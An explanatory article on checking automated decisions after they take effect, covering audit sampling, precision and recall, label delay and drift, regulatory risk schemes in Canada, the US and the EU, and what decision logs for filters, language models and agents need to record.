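# After-the-fact accuracy review of real-time automated decisions

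## What does it mean to let a system decide now and check it later?

After-the-fact review means checking automated decisions once they have taken effect, to measure how often they are right and to correct how the system makes future decisions. The system acts immediately, without anyone approving each case, and people usually check only a small share of the decisions later.

Most people encounter automated decisions that are checked only afterwards every day. A spam filter moves a message to the junk folder moments after it arrives, and the email provider learns of a mistake only if the recipient finds the message and retrieves it. At a company's help desk, software reads each complaint and routes it to billing, deliveries or technical support; when it picks the wrong team, somebody there forwards the ticket and the customer loses an hour. Online marketplaces screen new advertisements for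 forbidden goods before any buyer sees them. These are mostly low-sensitivity decisions, meaning that their errors are individually small, soon noticed and easy to reverse. The software can also be simple. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) counts a list of fixed rules as automated decision-making, just as it counts a machine-learning model. The Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

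### The cycle

Imagine a marketplace where sellers post 1,000,000 listings a day. A filter judges each listing as it comes in. On an ordinary day it blocks 20,000 and lets the other 980,000 go live. Supervising this filter after the fact takes five steps, which then repeat:

1. Decide. The filter reads the text and photographs of a listing and publishes or blocks it in a fraction of a second.
2. Record. The marketplace stores what the filter saw, what it decided and which version of it decided. This store is the decision log.
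3. Review. Some days later, moderators take a random selection of past decisions from the log (an audit sample) and work out the right answer for each, with more time and often more information than the filter had.
4. Estimate. Analysts turn the moderators' verdicts on the sample into an estimate for all the million decisions.
5. Change. Engineers adjust the filter, for instance by rewriting a rule or retraining a model, and the new version starts deciding.

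The steps depend on one another. If the log is poor, a moderator may judge a listing that the seller has edited since the filter checked it. If nobody acts on the estimate, the review doesn't improve the filter's decisions.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) covers much of this cycle. EU institutions can use it to assess whether they sample and analyse decision logs at a defined rate, such as 10%, and whether the samples include both positive and negative outcomes. Including both matters because a marketplace that reviewed only its blocked listings would never find out what its filter wrongly lets through. The checklist also covers whether institutions look for the root causes of failures and use feedback from users in retraining.

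### Before, during or after

A person can oversee an automated decision at several moments, and the timing determines what they can still do about it. The EDPS paper names the design of the system, real-time monitoring, and audits after the decision. It focuses on real-time monitoring because an operator can then still step in before a decision takes effect.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, divide the running phase further by what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose a moderator reviews a queue of new marketplace listings. If no listing goes live until she clicks "approve", Baum and Laux call her a gate. If every listing goes live after thirty seconds unless she clicks "stop", they call her a switch. Her screen might look the same in both cases, but when she goes to lunch, new listings stop going live in the first case and continue to go live unreviewed in the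 second.

A moderator who reads last week's log has neither power. She can change what the filter does next week, but it is too late to stop what it did last week. Baum and Laux distinguish later review from live supervision by whether the decision can still be stopped, not by how much time has passed. If the marketplace held each day's listings overnight and released them only after a batch check, they would class the check as a slower form of live supervision.

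The popular vocabulary of "loops" is less helpful here. The glossary of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) defines the terms in a typical way. A human is "in the loop" if the system needs approval to act, "on the loop" if it acts alone but a human can intervene, and "out of the loop" if it is fully autonomous. When a team audits a filter every Monday but nobody watches it live, Baum and Laux consider the humans on the loop, in an "asynchronous" form, but a reader of the Cambridge glossary could reasonably consider them out of it. It seems safer to ask whether anybody can still stop a given decision before it takes effect, which nobody can do under after-the-fact review.

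The evidence the EDPS collected weakens the case for having a person approve automated decisions before they take effect wherever possible. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and, in some places, managers who discouraged or forbade overrides. In a study of 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms, accuracy dropped significantly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists. People who monitor a system live can also get bored. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver who was supposed to supervise the car was watching a television show on her phone. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983, when she pointed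 out that an organisation installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly.

These cases are all more serious than a blocked listing, and they undermine the assumption that a person placed ahead of a decision is a real check just by being there. They don't show that checking afterwards would have worked better, and in Arizona it plainly would not have.

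### Why organisations accept the delay

Reviewers check a sample mostly because checking every decision would take too many people. If a moderator needs thirty seconds per listing, a million listings a day take about 8,300 hours to review, which would require more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts without a break, every day of the year. A random sample of 1,000 listings takes one person about a day. Even the checklist's example rate of 10% would require about 100 moderators, so a percentage that suits a public office with a few hundred decisions a week may be far too high for a marketplace.

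Human review of every decision is even less feasible for email. According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages every minute. Reviewing each blocked message for one second would occupy more than 160,000 people at any given moment, not counting the review of messages the filter let through.

Speed is another reason, separate from cost, to check decisions afterwards. Approval in advance delays every case, including the great majority that are fine, and holds up people who are waiting for an email or hoping to sell a sofa that afternoon. When mistakes are small, the delay can easily do more harm than the mistakes would have. AI investment in finance loosely fits this reasoning. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, whose survey included 352 financial firms, found that they had invested most heavily in AI where the business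 case was established and "the consequences of failure are bounded", as in back-office automation. The finding doesn't show how firms check the AI they use.

The EDPS accepts sampling as a practical way to handle high volume but raises two objections. Reviewers see a decision only after it has taken effect, so the harm may already have happened. People whose cases fall outside the sample may also suffer errors that nobody notices, which is especially worrying if the system does badly on one group. To reduce these problems, the EDPS recommends choosing samples that represent different groups, examining risky or low-confidence cases more closely, making sure findings lead to system updates, and being open about the method.

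How serious the objections are depends on the decision. The high-volume settings the EDPS has in mind are welfare payments, police work and medical triage, where an error found a week late may already have done lasting damage. A seller whose lamp listing stays offline for a week loses less. High volume alone is a reason to want after-the-fact review, but it isn't evidence that such review is safe, and an audit days later can't protect people from errors that do their damage within minutes.

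### Counting the mistakes

The marketplace filter can block a listing that follows the rules (a wrong block) or let through one that breaks them (a missed violation). To tell which decisions were wrong, somebody needs the true outcome for each case, which is the correct answer learned later from events or from a careful reviewer. Engineers also call it the label or the ground truth.

Suppose that for one day the marketplace somehow obtained the true outcome for every listing, and that the count came out like this:

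| | Broke the rules | Followed the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 18,000 | 2,000 (wrong blocks) | 20,000 |
| Let through | 6,000 (missed violations) | 974,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 24,000 | 976,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of cases the system acted on where action was right, here 18,000 out of 20,000, or 90%. Recall is the share of cases needing action that the system acted on, here 18,000 out of 24,000, or 75%.

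The share of all decisions that were correct, 99.2%, is a poor measure of how well the filter works. Nearly all listings are lawful, so a filter that blocked nothing would still score 97.6%.

Raising recall usually lowers precision, and vice versa. If engineers made the filter stricter, so that it blocked 30,000 listings a day and caught 21,000 of the violations, recall would rise to 87.5%, but precision would fall to 70% and 9,000 legitimate listings would be blocked each day. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a missed violation is compared with a wrong block, which is a judgement the marketplace has to make.

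On the day of a decision, the marketplace knows only the right-hand column of the table. It learns the rest after a label delay, the time between a decision and when its true outcome is known. This delay differs between the two kinds of mistake. A seller whose lamp listing is wrongly blocked may appeal the same afternoon, while a buyer who receives a counterfeit handbag may complain three weeks later. Many missed violations never draw a complaint. If the marketplace judged Monday's decisions on Tuesday using only complaints, its filter would look too strict merely because wrong blocks are reported sooner. Paying moderators to examine a random sample provides true outcomes sooner, including for cases nobody would have complained about.

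Measurements also become outdated, because the conditions the filter works in keep changing. Input drift is a change in the kinds of cases a system receives. In December, for example, the marketplace may get far more toys and far fewer sofas than engineers expected when they built the filter, even though the rules on what people may sell haven't changed.

Concept drift is a change in the correct answer for the same kind of case. If the marketplace bans a type of e-cigarette on 1 March, a listing for it that the filter correctly allowed in February becomes a missed violation in March, even though its text is the same.

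### Repairing one decision and improving the next

A review of automated decisions can correct individual mistakes, such as by restoring a wrongly blocked lamp listing, or improve later decisions, such as by adjusting the filter so that it stops blocking lamps. These aims need different processes, and an organisation can be good at one while neglecting the other. A company that says it "reviews its automated decisions" may therefore not put the wrong ones right, although people tend to assume that it does.

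Reviewing a sample is far more useful for improving the system than for correcting its individual mistakes. If moderators check 500 of the day's 20,000 blocked listings, they should find about 50 wrong blocks, which is enough to estimate precision at around 90% and perhaps to notice that lamps are a problem. They can restore those 50 listings, but about 1,950 other wrongly blocked listings stay blocked.

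A seller who appeals a decision gets it reviewed, whether or not it was in a sample. The EDPS also wants organisations to use appeals and other feedback to find where a system needs recalibrating. This is sensible, but sellers don't appeal when the filter misses a fake handbag, so a marketplace that relied on appeals alone would learn about wrong blocks and almost never about missed violations.

Email filtering shows how the two aims can be combined. Neil Kumaran, a product manager at Google, explains in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (2022) that the filters learn when users mark a message as spam or signal that they want a sender's mail. Marking a message as spam therefore removes it from one person's inbox and helps to train the filter for everybody. Microsoft's zero-hour auto purge rechecks cloud mailboxes for spam, phishing and malware that got through. According to *Detect messages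 with spam or malware using Zero-hour auto purge*, the feature monitors updates to the company's spam and malware signatures, the patterns its filters use to recognise bad mail. If it now identifies a delivered message as spam, it moves the message to the junk folder, provided the recipient has not read it yet. It also returns wrongly junked messages to the inbox and removes newly detected malware even from mail the recipient has already opened.

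When Microsoft improves its filter, it also applies what it has learned to old decisions and corrects them. This takes a deliberate extra step. If a marketplace filter blocks a seller's lamp in March and is updated in April to allow lamps, the March listing stays blocked unless somebody runs the new version over the old blocks or the seller asks for a review.

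## Which decisions can safely be checked only afterwards?

An organisation can judge in advance whether its system's mistakes can safely be left for later review. It needs to know how much harm one error does, whether anyone can undo it, whether the person affected will notice, how long the error is likely to go undetected, and how many decisions the system makes.

The harm from one error should be small for nearly everyone, not just on average. A help-desk ticket sent to the wrong team delays almost any customer by about an hour. A benefit payment that arrives two weeks late may annoy one claimant and get another evicted, and the average harm would not reveal the eviction.

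Reversibility is easy to overrate, because reversing a decision doesn't always undo its consequences. A marketplace can easily restore a listing it wrongly blocked, but it can't bring back the buyers who went elsewhere in the meantime.

People affected by an error are often the first to find it, if they can see it. Someone who finds an advertisement for pills in her inbox knows the spam filter missed it. If the filter junks a job offer, she may never learn that the employer wrote to her.

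The harm from a wrong decision builds up until someone notices the error. A misrouted ticket is noticed within hours, but a lender may not learn for a year that it should have rejected a loan.

A system that makes more decisions makes more mistakes, and a single faulty rule can repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone reads the log. But high volume is also a reason to check only a sample. An office that makes only 40 decisions a month has little reason to sample, since somebody can check them all.

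The table applies every test except volume, which depends on the organisation, to some familiar decisions.

| Wrong decision | Harm | Can anyone undo the consequences? | Will the person notice? | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a ticket to the wrong team | An hour's delay | Yes | Yes | Hours |
| Junking a wanted email | Usually small, occasionally a lost job offer | Only if the recipient finds it in time | Often not | Days, or never |
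| Blocking a casual seller's lamp | A delayed sale | Mostly | Yes | Hours or days |
| Refusing a mortgage | A lost house purchase | Rarely | They see the refusal, but may not know it was a mistake | Weeks, or never |
| Deleting the only copy of a customer's files | Permanent loss | No | Eventually | Too late |

A good result on one test can't make up for a bad result on another. A customer whose files have been deleted may notice within the hour but still be unable to recover them. Organisations can sometimes change the decision so that it passes. Email providers put suspected spam in a folder instead of destroying it, and a storage company could keep deleted files recoverable for a month.

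### Scoring the impact in Canada

The EDPS accepts that oversight should match risk, and says in its checklist that lower-risk processing may justify lighter approaches. It is difficult to decide what counts as lower risk. Canada's federal government has a scheme close to the tests above. Before a department automates a decision that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests, its officials must fill in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The tool's 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and the score places the project at one of four levels, from level I (little to no impact) to level IV (very high impact). The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives officials a choice of four answers on reversibility, from "reversible" to "irreversible", and four on duration, from brief to perpetual.

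The level determines many of the department's duties. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, at least one qualified expert must review a level II or III system before launch, and at least two must review a level IV system. A level I system needs no peer review, but at every level departments must monitor outcomes and offer people any available way to challenge a decision.

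Canada has been revising other level I duties. An earlier text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* did not require level I projects to notify the public, train staff or get senior approval. The draft in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) required all three, with approval from an assistant deputy minister. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists more transparency, stronger senior-level accountability, and better testing and monitoring among the amendment's aims. Both the earlier text and the draft let lower-level systems decide without direct human involvement but require a person to make the final decision at the higher levels, which is roughly the boundary between after-the-fact review and prior approval.

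The scheme's weakness is that it adds points up. The impact questions together are worth 52 points, or 31% of the total, and level II runs from 26% to 50%, so a project with the worst possible answers on impact and no points elsewhere would count as "moderate impact". No real project would score like that, but under this scheme irreversibility only adds points and never decides the level by itself. An organisation that borrows the questionnaire would do well to let an "irreversible" answer alone rule out checking decisions only afterwards.

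The questionnaire doesn't apply to many everyday systems. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes email spam filters from the directive, as well as systems that sort applications by age or province under a rule set in law. It includes systems that sort applications by complexity using criteria that a machine has worked out.

### A level I system in practice

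Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows the scheme applied to a real system. When new information arrives about an employment insurance claim, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. About 300,000 of these tasks have arisen each year since 2013, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce the backlog, the department trained a model to predict whether recalculating an older claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department could then close the "no change" cases and assign officers to the rest.

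The department rated the effects as reversible and brief, and the project received a level I rating. Staff spot-check a random selection of the "no change" cases, and an officer recalculates if a claimant enquires. On paper, this is a good candidate for after-the-fact review.

It does much worse on whether the person will notice an error. The worst case the department identified is a claimant who is owed more money but whose claim the model classes as "no change". She doesn't know she is owed the money, so she has little reason to enquire. The level I rules that applied to the project didn't require the department to tell her that a model was involved. Correcting the error would be easy, but finding it depends almost entirely on the spot checks.

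The published accuracy figure doesn't establish how often this happens. The department reports that the model accurately identifies claims with no change "at a rate of 90%". If that means 90% of the claims it closed had no change (precision), then 10,000 of every 100,000 closed claims should have stayed open, though some of those claimants had been overpaid rather than underpaid. If it means the model found 90% of the unchanged claims (recall), then the other 10% went to officers, which harms nobody, and the number of wrongly closed claims remains unknown. The 2025 questionnaire includes a question, missing from this older assessment, about the impact on people whom a system wrongly includes or overlooks.

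### Whose harm counts at a bank

American bank supervisors instead base oversight on how material a model is. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of relying on quantitative models. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), a bank judges a model's materiality from its purpose and from how much of the bank's business depends on it. For a model it deems immaterial, the bank may do little more than keep track of the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. More important models should get closer and more rigorous oversight.

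This is narrower than official permission for after-the-fact review. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and they suggest measuring a model's importance by factors such as the size of the portfolio it affects. A model that handles a few hundred small loans could be immaterial to a large bank even if its mistakes are serious for the borrowers. A finding of immateriality therefore doesn't show that the decisions are low-sensitivity, though other laws may still protect those borrowers.

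SR 26-2 also isn't enforceable. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't cover generative AI, AI agents or simple rule-based software, so a bank that lets a language model answer customers can't cite it to justify light monitoring.

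The agencies advise banks to assess models together as well as individually, because several models may rely on the same data or assumptions. This advice is useful well beyond banking. For example, ten systems that each seem too minor to worry about can all go wrong at the same time if they share an address database.

### Lists of uses and tests of effect

The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their use. Its high-risk category includes stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

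A list is easier to apply than a score. A company that builds software to screen job applicants knows to expect high-risk duties, whereas ordinary spam filters and ticket routers aren't on the list. But a category can't capture every difference between individual cases, so the Act exempts some systems in listed areas, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify. The European Commission proposed dropping the requirement to register exempt systems in an EU database, but according to the law firm Cooley, legislators kept it in a simplified form.

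High-risk status doesn't mean that a person must approve every decision, but providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them while they run. The Act also requires logging and monitoring. After-the-fact review can meet only some of these requirements.

The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), classes a federal agency's use of AI as "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The agency must then test the system before deployment, monitor it, arrange human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal.

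The words "principal basis" make the classification depend on how staff work in practice. An agency might describe a score as one input among many while its caseworkers accept it nearly every time. The law firm DLA Piper describes this pattern in its commentary on the EDPS checklist, giving the case of an organisation that presents an output as a recommendation but treats it internally as the default decision. An agency can check for this by counting how often caseworkers depart from the score.

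### When the law gives people a right to a human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

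Reviewing a sample later doesn't take a decision outside these limits. The Dutch data protection authority's consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) explains that a decision is "solely" automated when there is no meaningful human intervention. If a lender's software refuses 10,000 applications and an auditor reads 200 of them a week later, all 10,000 refusals took effect without anyone intervening. Token human involvement isn't enough either. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for British public bodies by London's local-government technology office and a law firm, advises that human review should be timely, meaningful and competent.

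Britain has since loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. *Human review*, from the British data protection regulator (the ICO), confirms that the Act's data protection provisions are in force. The ICO's draft guidance, quoted by Inside Privacy, described the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the rules remain stricter for special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

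British organisations therefore have more freedom to let software make a significant decision first and offer human review afterwards. People have a right to this review but must request it, so it helps only those who suspect a mistake and have the energy to pursue it. A lender that automates mortgage refusals may comply with British law and still fail most of the tests in the table.

### Would a person checking first do better?

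All of this assumes that human involvement protects people when stakes are high. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies requiring human oversight and concluded that this assumption is mostly wrong. People generally can't do what the policies expect, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and overriding only those. Green argues that the policies also cause harm by making flawed systems easier to adopt, since a person is supposedly watching them, and by letting vendors and agencies avoid responsibility when the systems fail.

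Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, and to submit both to public review before it adopts the algorithm. This standard is stricter than that of most of the schemes above. Green doesn't conclude that agencies should check decisions afterwards instead of relying on human oversight, and his standard would apply equally to an agency that proposed to rely on audits.

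Letting people adjust recommendations can make the final predictions less accurate. In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova gave 292 students a prediction task and let them choose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate participant. Some students had to use the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it. Students chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and the share was 7 percentage points higher when they could make adjustments. But they were less likely to adjust the recommendations when these were least accurate, and their final predictions were less accurate than those of students who had to use the recommendations unchanged.

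This was a small study of students doing an online task, so it is weak evidence about experienced benefits officers who can telephone the claimant. But it suggests that adding a person can lower accuracy, which is a reason besides delay not to require prior approval for low-sensitivity decisions.

Checking only afterwards is harder to justify when a decision is irreversible. If a storage company's software proposes 1,000 permanent deletions a day and 20 are mistakes, a bored reviewer who catches only a quarter of the mistakes saves five customers' files every day. An audit the following week would save none of the 20, however careful the auditor, though it may prevent later mistakes. The reviewer will also stop some correct deletions, but this usually only delays them.

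Even weak prior approval can be worth having when a decision can't be corrected later and waiting does little harm. The case for it is much weaker when waiting is dangerous, as when software dispatches ambulances. The company still has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, as Green would insist, because reviewers who approve everything provide no protection.

### The seller who lives on her listings

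For most sellers, the marketplace's listing filter can safely be reviewed after the fact. If it wrongly blocks an old lamp from someone's attic, the lamp sells a week later instead.

Suppose a woman makes lamps for a living. She has 40 listings, all with similar wording, and earns €100 a day from them after costs. On Friday evening, engineers update the filter, which then wrongly matches a phrase in her descriptions to a banned type of battery and blocks all 40 listings.

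She notices within the hour, but the decision does badly on the other tests. If appeals take a week, she loses €700, which may be her rent. The marketplace can restore the listings but not the week's sales, and some regular customers may have found another supplier. The 40 errors affecting her also share a single cause, so the loss falls on one person instead of being spread over 40 people.

The audit sample is unlikely to get most of her 40 blocked listings restored. If moderators review 500 of that day's 20,000 blocked listings, each of hers has a 2.5% chance of selection, and there is about a 36% chance that they see none of them. Even if they see one and restore it, the other 39 stay blocked unless somebody looks for related cases.

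Her situation could also change the legal position. In their 2018 guidelines on Article 22, the EU's data protection authorities recognised that processing with little impact on most people can significantly affect others. A block that is trivial for the attic seller could therefore count as a significant decision when it cuts off someone else's income. Sensitivity depends on the person as well as the type of decision, so "listing blocks" is too broad a category.

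To deal with this, the marketplace could have a moderator check any block that would remove most of an established seller's listings before it takes effect, and keep reviewing other blocks afterwards. If 400 of the daily 20,000 blocks met that condition, reviewing them at thirty seconds each would take a little over three hours. However, the delay would give criminals who hijack old accounts more time to sell. For goods that could injure a buyer, such as a heater with faulty wiring, the marketplace should still block at once and have a moderator check the block the same day.

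## What has to be recorded when each decision is made?

A decision log has to contain enough for someone unfamiliar with a case to work out later what the system did with it. When the lamp-maker appeals on Saturday morning, the moderator who picks up her case has never seen her listings, and the engineers who changed the filter have gone home, so the moderator depends on what the marketplace stored when the filter made its decisions.

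Below is a complete entry for one of her 40 lamps. The marketplace had banned sales of loose 18650 cells, a common size of rechargeable lithium battery, and her description mentions that size.

| Field | Entry for one lamp | What reviewers can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision identifier | D-90417733 | Tell this decision from others about the same listing |
| Case identifier | Listing 48220917, revision 3, seller S-5518 | Find related decisions |
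| Time | Friday 6 March 2026, 18:42:07 | Tell whether the decision came before or after a change |
| Inputs | Title; full description, including "takes one 18650 cell, not supplied"; two photographs; account age (6 years); refunds (2) | Judge the case on what the filter had to go on |
| Versions | Model M-112, rule set R-58 | Rerun the decision, or trace errors to an update |
| Score | 0.07 | Find borderline cases |
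| Threshold | 0.80 | Tell whether the score led to the block |
| Rules matched | Battery-14 | Tell which rule led to the block |
| Action | Blocked | Count wrong blocks and missed violations |
| Random choice | None; probability of blocking was 1 | Correct estimates for actions the system chose by chance |
| Outcome key | D-90417733, in a separate table of true outcomes | Match the right answer to the decision when it arrives |

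The listing and the decision need separate identifiers because the filter may evaluate the same listing many times. The filter published this lamp in January and blocked it in March. If analysts attached a verdict of "wrong block" only to the listing, nobody could tell which decision it referred to.

Logged scores are useful even when nobody disputes a decision. If the marketplace considers lowering its threshold from 0.80 to 0.70, analysts can count the past listings that scored between the two and ask moderators to check some of them. Without logged scores, they would first have to rerun the old model on every stored listing.

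Some systems deliberately randomize some decisions, such as letting one in a hundred suspicious listings go live to find out whether it breaks the rules. For these systems, the log must include the probability of the chosen action, which analysts need for later estimates. This marketplace exempts its safety rules from such experiments, so the probability of blocking the lamp was 1.

### Reconstructing the wrong block

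The moderator first checks the score. It was 0.07, far below the threshold, so the lamp's listing would have stayed up based on the score alone. The entry also lists rule Battery-14, which matched the words "18650 cell". The stored description continues with "not supplied", so the seller was offering the lamp without a battery, which the marketplace allows. The moderator therefore records the block as wrong in the table of true outcomes.

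An engineer can then find out why the filter blocked the lamp on Friday after publishing the same text in January under an older rule set, R-57. She runs the stored inputs through R-57 and the newer R-58 with the same model. The filter publishes the lamp under R-57 and blocks it under R-58, so the new rule caused the block. She then searches the log for other blocks in which Battery-14 matched and the score was below 0.80. She finds 310, of which 40 are the lamp-maker's and most of the rest are torches. Moderators can check them all without waiting for the sellers to appeal.

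If the marketplace had logged only a listing number and the word "blocked", the moderator could still have read the page and restored the lamp. But the filter might have blocked it again at the next check, and nobody would have known about the torches.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that a log gives the order of events but doesn't explain them. The engineer found the cause by rerunning the decision, which she could do only because the marketplace had kept R-57 in working order. Recording a version number is therefore of little use unless someone can still run that version.

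Investigators also need to know what each version changed and who approved it. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs the model version, the instructions and settings in force that day, and a record of who approved them. In many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording technical changes and human approvals in one dated trail, so that an investigator who sees an identifier such as "R-58" in an entry can look up its history.

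### Storing inputs as they stood

The record has to include the listing's content at the time of the decision, not just the listing number, because the seller may edit the page before a reviewer sees it. By Monday the lamp-maker may have deleted the sentence about batteries in the hope of getting her listing back. A moderator who opened the current page would then conclude that the filter had blocked an ordinary brass lamp for no reason. A dishonest seller could also replace the photographs of a fake handbag before appealing.

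Some inputs change without anyone editing them. Suppose a new seller has no refunds when the filter publishes her handbag listings, and 30 refunds a month later because the handbags were fake. A reviewer who looks up the refund count then will think the filter missed an obvious warning, although the warning didn't exist when the filter made its decision.

The damage is worse if engineers retrain the filter on values they looked up after the decisions were made. The model learns that sellers with 30 refunds sell counterfeits, and it does very well on past cases because the refund count already reflects the true outcome. It then fails on new sellers, who have no refunds yet.

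*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016), from Microsoft, lists incorrect data collection and difficulty in debugging among the sources of technical debt, the extra work that engineering shortcuts create later. It proposes a general service that makes decisions, logs them, learns from the log and deploys the result in one loop, so that each application's team doesn't have to build its own logging.

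Storage space is rarely a good reason to record less text. If each listing's text and account details take up 5 kilobytes, a million listings a day need 5 gigabytes, or 450 gigabytes over 90 days, which fits on an ordinary laptop drive. Photographs take much more space, but the marketplace can store each one once and refer to it from every decision that used it.

### When a language model or an agent decides

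Suppose the marketplace replaces its filter with a language model that reads each listing alongside the relevant policy page. The inputs now include the model's standing instructions and the policy text it retrieved, as well as the listing. Ojewale and colleagues recommend versioning instructions, document indexes and tool settings along with the model, because changing any of them can alter the decisions.

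The model's name may not identify its version. The open-source project OpenTelemetry sets common formats for monitoring data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has separate fields for the model a company requests and the model that generates the response. A company might request "gpt-4" and receive a response from "gpt-4-0613". If it logs only "gpt-4", the log won't show when the supplier switches to another version, even though the switch may change the company's decisions.

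Rerunning a decision is also less conclusive, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Companies can log the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the outputs are, and the seed, a number that initialises the random choices. But according to OpenTelemetry, repeating a seed only makes the same result more likely. The marketplace therefore has to store the original output. An engineer can still run the case 20 times to see how often the model blocks the lamp. If it does so 19 times, the instructions probably need fixing, whereas three blocks would suggest the original one was due to chance.

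For an agent, which is a model that carries out a task in several steps using other software, the record must include every step. If a help-desk agent reads a complaint, looks up the order and sends a €15 refund to the wrong customer, reviewers need the lookup result to tell whether the order system returned the wrong order or the agent misread the right one. Running the agent again might send another refund, so they have to replay the case with the stored results in place of the live software.

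*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including plans it rejected. Where several agents work together, it makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping their records coherent. Reasoning traces can help a reviewer see where a task went wrong, but they may leave out what drove the model's answer. For the misdirected refund, the stored lookup result is better evidence than the reasoning trace.

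Companies that rely on default settings may log very little of this. OpenTelemetry advises toolmakers not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, because they are often large and sensitive. Recording retrieved documents, tool arguments and tool results is also optional. With the defaults, the marketplace would have a record of which model it used and how much text the model processed, but not of the text itself.

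Even after opting in, a log may lack the text of a retrieved document, because the convention recommends only an identifier and a relevance score as a minimum. If the marketplace rewrites its battery policy next week, the same identifier may point to different text, so the log should also contain the text or its version.

These conventions aren't settled. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August.

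Even a complete record of inputs, outputs and model versions can miss what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that many serious failures in high-risk work come from confusion about who was responsible, or from people not exercising the oversight they were supposed to. A listing filter that acts alone involves few human actions to record, but a help desk should at least log when a person overrides the software and what they chose instead.

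### What EU law requires

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring by the provider (usually the developer), and let the deployer (the organisation using the system) monitor how it operates.

For most high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't list the fields to record. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* translates the article's purposes into engineering terms, including a log of each output the system produces and identifiers for the datasets behind it. More detailed standards are being developed. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and a related European one was out for comment.

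The EU AI Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. They don't have to record the model version, score or threshold. They also don't have to record inputs that produced no match, so reviewers with only the required data could look for false matches but not missed ones.

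Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* sets out the provider's duty, and paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's. Financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance keep the logs as part of the documentation those rules require.

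Six months can be too short a retention period for accuracy review. A lender that learns after a year that a loan has gone bad would already have deleted the inputs behind its decision. To find out what the model got wrong, it has to keep those inputs until the loan's outcome is known and the review is finished.

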